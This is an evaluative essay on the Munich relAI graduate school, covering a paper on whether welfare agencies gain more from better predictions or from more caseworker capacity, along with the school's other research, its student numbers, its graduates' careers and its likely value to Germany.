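Many governments use software to predict who will need help most, so that caseworkers can look at those people first. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) asked whether an agency with some extra money should improve its predictions or pay for more caseworkers and check more people.

In their model, β is the share of the population that counts as worst-off, and α is the share that the agency can afford to screen. R² measures the quality of the predictions, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The value of the whole system, V, is the share of the worst-off whom the screening reaches. If people's outcomes and the prediction errors both follow bell curves, then

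V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a cut-off point on the standard bell curve, and ρ, the square root of R², is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Φ₂ is the probability that someone falls below both cut-offs, meaning they are badly off and the software predicts it.

The paper compares the two ways of spending money using the "prediction-access ratio", which is the gain in V from a small increase in α divided by the gain from an equal increase in R². Suppose that α and β are both 15 percent and R² is 0.15. By the formula, screening one more percent of the population reaches about 1.6 percentage points more of the worst-off, while raising R² by 0.01 adds about 0.7 points. The ratio is roughly 2.4, so the agency should pay for more screening unless a point of capacity costs more than 2.4 times as much as a point of R².

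The ratio stays above 1 in most of the range where real systems operate. It drops towards zero when the predictions are almost worthless, because even a small improvement then helps a lot. It also drops when the predictions are almost perfect and the agency can screen exactly as many people as are worst-off.

The authors then tested this on German administrative records of 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model to predict how long a newly registered person would stay unemployed, using spells from 2010 and 2011, and tested it on spells from 2015, much as a real office would have had to do. Its R² was only 0.15, which is fairly typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15 percent of the spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

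Screening the 10 percent of jobseekers with the worst predicted outcomes reached 28 percent of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25 percent reached 56 percent. The bell-curve formula gives about 23 and 47 percent, so it slightly underestimates the reach for these data. To reach at least 75 percent, an office would have to screen some 40 percent of all jobseekers, about 25 percentage points more than the target group's share.

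A much simpler model, a decision tree with four levels of questions that fits on a sheet of paper, did nearly as well, with a V 1 to 8 percent lower. An office could make up for that by screening somewhat more people, and its caseworkers could understand the tree.

The paper is persuasive about how to find people, but it does not show how many of them would get a job. V goes up when an office finds someone, even if the office has nothing useful to offer them. The paper also assumes that screening someone unnecessarily does no harm, which would be harder to defend if the screening led to compulsory courses.

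### What relAI contributed to the paper

Perdomo told the DAAD that a relAI researcher's stay had led to a prize-winning paper, probably this one. He named neither the guest nor the paper, but Fischer-Abaigar and the ICML award fit his description. It is unclear how long the stay lasted or who paid for it, though relAI does fund stays abroad.

Perdomo brought the prediction-access ratio to the collaboration, having introduced it in 2024 for a related problem. Fischer-Abaigar and Kern had already published on algorithms in public administration, and their choice of variables followed an earlier study of German jobseekers by Bach and colleagues. A visit may well have led the researchers to combine this work, although they could also have met at a conference.

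In their acknowledgements, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues thank the Zuse Schools programme for its support, which is a further reason to connect the paper with relAI. They also thank the Volkswagen Foundation, which financed a project on AI and cities, but do not specify what each funder paid for. The title page lists LMU and MCML, but not relAI, as the Munich authors' institutions, so a count of papers by affiliation would miss the school's most famous one.

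Even so, this is the best-documented case of relAI making a difference to research. The authors credit the programme, and a co-author from outside the school credits the stay.

Continuing in the same direction, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues published a theory in February 2026 of predictions that change the thing they predict (Rodemann et al., 2026). For example, an employment office might predict that someone will be unemployed for a long time, then send them on a course that helps them find work sooner. They found that the more a model changes the world, the less it can learn from it, and illustrated this with German labour records from 1975 to 2017.

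### Other papers and prizes

Jed Guzelkabaagac, a relAI scholar and master's student at TUM, co-wrote a paper on privacy that ICML 2025 accepted as a spotlight. Guzelkabaagac says this places it in the top 2.6 percent of submissions. The paper uses differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to make it hard to tell from the finished model whether a particular record was in the data. If each training step uses only a random part of the data, the same amount of noise protects each record better, because any one record is usually absent. This extra protection is harder to calculate for data over time, such as a household's electricity use, because training cuts each series into overlapping pieces and one record can appear in several of them. The paper addresses this problem for forecasting models.

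Nil Ayday, a doctoral student, works on the mathematical foundations of AI. Her September 2025 paper is about graph neural networks, which learn from connected data such as molecules or groups of friends. These models do well on some graphs and badly on others. To find out why, Ayday calculates the exact error on unseen data, whereas theorists often calculate only an upper limit.

In November 2026 MCML introduced probly, a software package that adapts existing models to indicate how uncertain their outputs are. Its developers presented it in a talk at NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences. Two of the nine people MCML names, Sale and Hüllermeier, are from relAI, which is weak grounds for counting the package as relAI's work.

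The same caution applies less strongly to Ayday's and Guzelkabaagac's papers. They show that the school trains people who do good research, but the same research might have been done without the school.

The DAAD also reports that relAI's students have won three best paper awards and one runner-up award at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, but it does not name the papers. Some of these may be workshop awards, which are easier to win than those of the main conferences. For SECAI, the Zuse School in Dresden and Leipzig, the DAAD counts more than 200 papers by doctoral students and names a spin-off company, SpiNNcloud. It gives no total for relAI and names no spin-off.

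Prizes for fellows are even harder to credit to relAI. Valentin Hofmann, who studies language models at LMU, became a relAI fellow in spring 2026, according to AI-HUB@LMU's *Newsletter April 2026* (2026). In November, MCML announced that a paper he co-wrote on how audio models treat different accents had won an award at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. His half a year of membership probably had little to do with the award, though relAI could list it among its fellows' successes.

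### Little work on alignment

relAI's students seem to do little work on AI alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend and making sure that a very capable system does not deceive its users or resist correction.

Nine recent papers and talks by students and recent graduates give a rough picture of relAI's research. Three are about uncertainty: Bülte and Sale's framework, Schneider's work on evaluating models, and probly. Ambekar's talk on unfamiliar data is about robustness, and Ayday's paper is loosely about it too. Guzelkabaagac's paper is about privacy, and Beier's talk was about systems that change over time. Fischer-Abaigar's two papers are about prediction in the welfare state, and the first comes closest to fairness because it deals with how to reach the people who are worst off. None of the nine is about alignment.

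This is not a representative sample, and in a school with more than 100 students somebody may well be working on the subject. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. TUM's page on relAI's control research, *Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in reliable AI*, lists risk-aware optimisation, diffusion models for control and mathematical descriptions of dynamical systems. Of the two fellows who joined in spring 2026, Björn Eskofier works on AI that supports decisions about therapy, and Hofmann's work on robust and fair language models is probably the nearest to alignment.

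Judging by the public record, relAI has done little work on how to control very advanced AI. This may be partly because its founders wrote their proposal before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when most academic work on reliability dealt with models that classify or forecast. Some of the methods could still be useful for alignment, since a system that can detect when it is uncertain can ask a human.

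### How many people relAI trains

The first master's and doctoral students were due to start in October 2022, according to LMU's *Kick-off relAI* (2022). In July 2023, Kutyniok counted eight master's students and 20 doctoral candidates. Ayday, who joined as a master's student, remembers a first cohort of 12. Her figure may include doctoral candidates who started at the same time, or some of the 12 may have left by July.

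relAI planned to fund 15 new master's students and ten new doctoral candidates a year. If it filled every place, and master's students stayed two years and doctoral candidates three, it would fund about 30 of each at a time. Unless it has expanded its intake, at least 40 of the more than 100 students that MDSI reported in 2026 must have other funding. Most of them are probably associated PhD candidates. The first-year figures also suggest this, because relAI had 20 doctoral candidates, twice the planned intake.

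relAI may improve the training of these associated candidates, but many of them would have done a doctorate in Munich anyway, so counting them all would overstate how many specialists it has added. Bülte, for example, had already started his doctorate when he joined.

Some other doctoral programmes in AI are much bigger than relAI's. IMPRS-IS, a Max Planck research school for intelligent systems, received 1,015 applications in 2026 and had 85 acceptances, with more expected. The European network ELLIS took 121 of 2,111 applicants as doctoral students in its 2025/26 round. relAI plans ten positions, but the IMPRS-IS and ELLIS figures exclude master's students, who make up more than half of relAI's planned intake.

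### From Turkey to a Munich doctorate

Ayday, a student representative, came from Turkey for the relAI master's programme and stayed for a doctorate with Debarghya Ghoshdastidar, who works on the theory of machine learning. Lüber (2026) reports in *Deep tech needs deep thinking* that she found it easy to decide to stay in Germany because relAI is a large community across universities, research groups and disciplines.

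The programme's planners intended this, and relAI probably deserves some credit, since Ayday gives its community as a reason for staying.

But Ayday is one of three students the DAAD chose to present the whole programme, and Lüber's article refers readers to the DAAD's feature about the same three. The DAAD was unlikely to choose someone who had left after a term. Ayday had already published a paper in 2021, before relAI existed, so she might have found a good place elsewhere. She is still in training, so Germany has kept her as a researcher for now, but she has not yet joined a German company.

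### Where graduates go

There seems to be no public list of where relAI's graduates work, partly because there cannot be many of them yet. A master's student who started in October 2022 and took two years would have finished in autumn 2024, and a doctoral candidate who began a three-year contract that same month would have finished in late 2025 at the earliest.

Fischer-Abaigar has apparently completed his doctorate, since LMU's entry for *Performative Learning Theory*, the February 2026 paper, gives him the title "Dr." Guzelkabaagac did a research internship at the University of Alberta in Canada and then went to Tübingen for his master's thesis, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's page about him. Both have stayed close to research, but two people are too few to show whether graduates prefer universities to companies, or Germany to other countries.

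In his early interview with the DAAD, Günnemann said relAI planned to set up an alumni network "in the longer run". He hoped that graduates who worked at top companies or became professors would later contribute to the school. Such a network would make it easy to find out where graduates went.

The schools' funder, the DAAD, requires each school to report how many people have graduated, with their gender, country of origin and degree, but not who employs them or whether they are still in Germany. One of the programme's goals is to qualify graduates for jobs in AI, which the schools measure by counting graduates who worked in teams across universities and received further training. In a made-up example in the DAAD's monitoring guide, 30 graduates meet the target by attending workshops on current AI topics. This count shows that training took place, but it includes graduates regardless of where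 they go on to work.

One of the programme's long-term goals is to help meet Germany's need for AI experts. The guide leaves such goals to a later evaluation, which is reasonable because careers take years to develop. But relAI has to apply for further funding before most of its doctoral graduates have had time to build careers, so those deciding may have little evidence besides papers, prizes and student numbers.

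### What Germany needs

The economic case for the Zuse Schools depends heavily on whether graduates stay in Germany. DAAD's *Jahresbericht 2025* cites a German Economic Institute study commissioned by DAAD. The study found that educating international students pays for itself several times over if they stay, through higher tax revenue, more skilled workers and economic growth. No figure is available for the share of relAI graduates who stay.

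Recruitment from abroad may also be getting harder. In winter 2024/25, 81 percent of Germany's technical universities reported a rise in new international master's students. A year later only 47 percent did, according to a DAAD survey published through the press service idw. Numbers at the other universities did not necessarily fall, and the survey covers all subjects, not only AI. If fewer good students would come to Munich without a scholarship, scholarships that attract them become more useful.

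relAI's direct effect on the national supply is bound to be small. At full intake it adds at most 25 funded places a year, and fewer new people than that, since some master's students move on to its doctoral positions. If the school matters to Germany, it is because these people are unusually good, or because other universities copy the model.

BMW called the Zuse Schools "a great advertisement for Germany" and praised them for attracting international talent and motivating it to stay. The DAAD published the statement in its own presentation of the programme, without naming anyone at BMW. The statement is about all three schools, one of which lists BMW as a partner, and gives no information on whether BMW has hired anyone from them. BMW may sincerely like a programme that trains possible recruits at public expense, but its endorsement does not show how many recruits there are.

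### Would it have happened anyway?

Munich was strong in this field before relAI. When the school started, its two directors and the four professors on its steering committee (Frauke Kreuter, Hüllermeier, Sandra Hirche and Daniel Rückert) already held their chairs. They would have supervised doctoral students and published papers without it. The DAAD's indicators do not adjust for this, because they count every paper on a school's research topic that involves one of its researchers.

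relAI's selectivity makes it harder still to judge the school by its students. It chooses people with excellent degrees, who tend to do well wherever they go, so a student's prize may reflect the school's training or only its selection. Recruiting a student who would otherwise have gone to Zurich or Stanford has some value too, but it is a different achievement from training one well.

A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed out would help to separate the two. relAI interviews candidates for its doctoral positions, most recently in February 2026, so it should know who came close. With ten places a year, five rounds would give about 50 successful candidates and perhaps as many near misses. This small sample would be enough to see whether the rejected candidates mostly ended up in Munich anyway, elsewhere in Germany or abroad. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would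 be at least as useful for the master's scholarships, where relAI's effect is probably largest.
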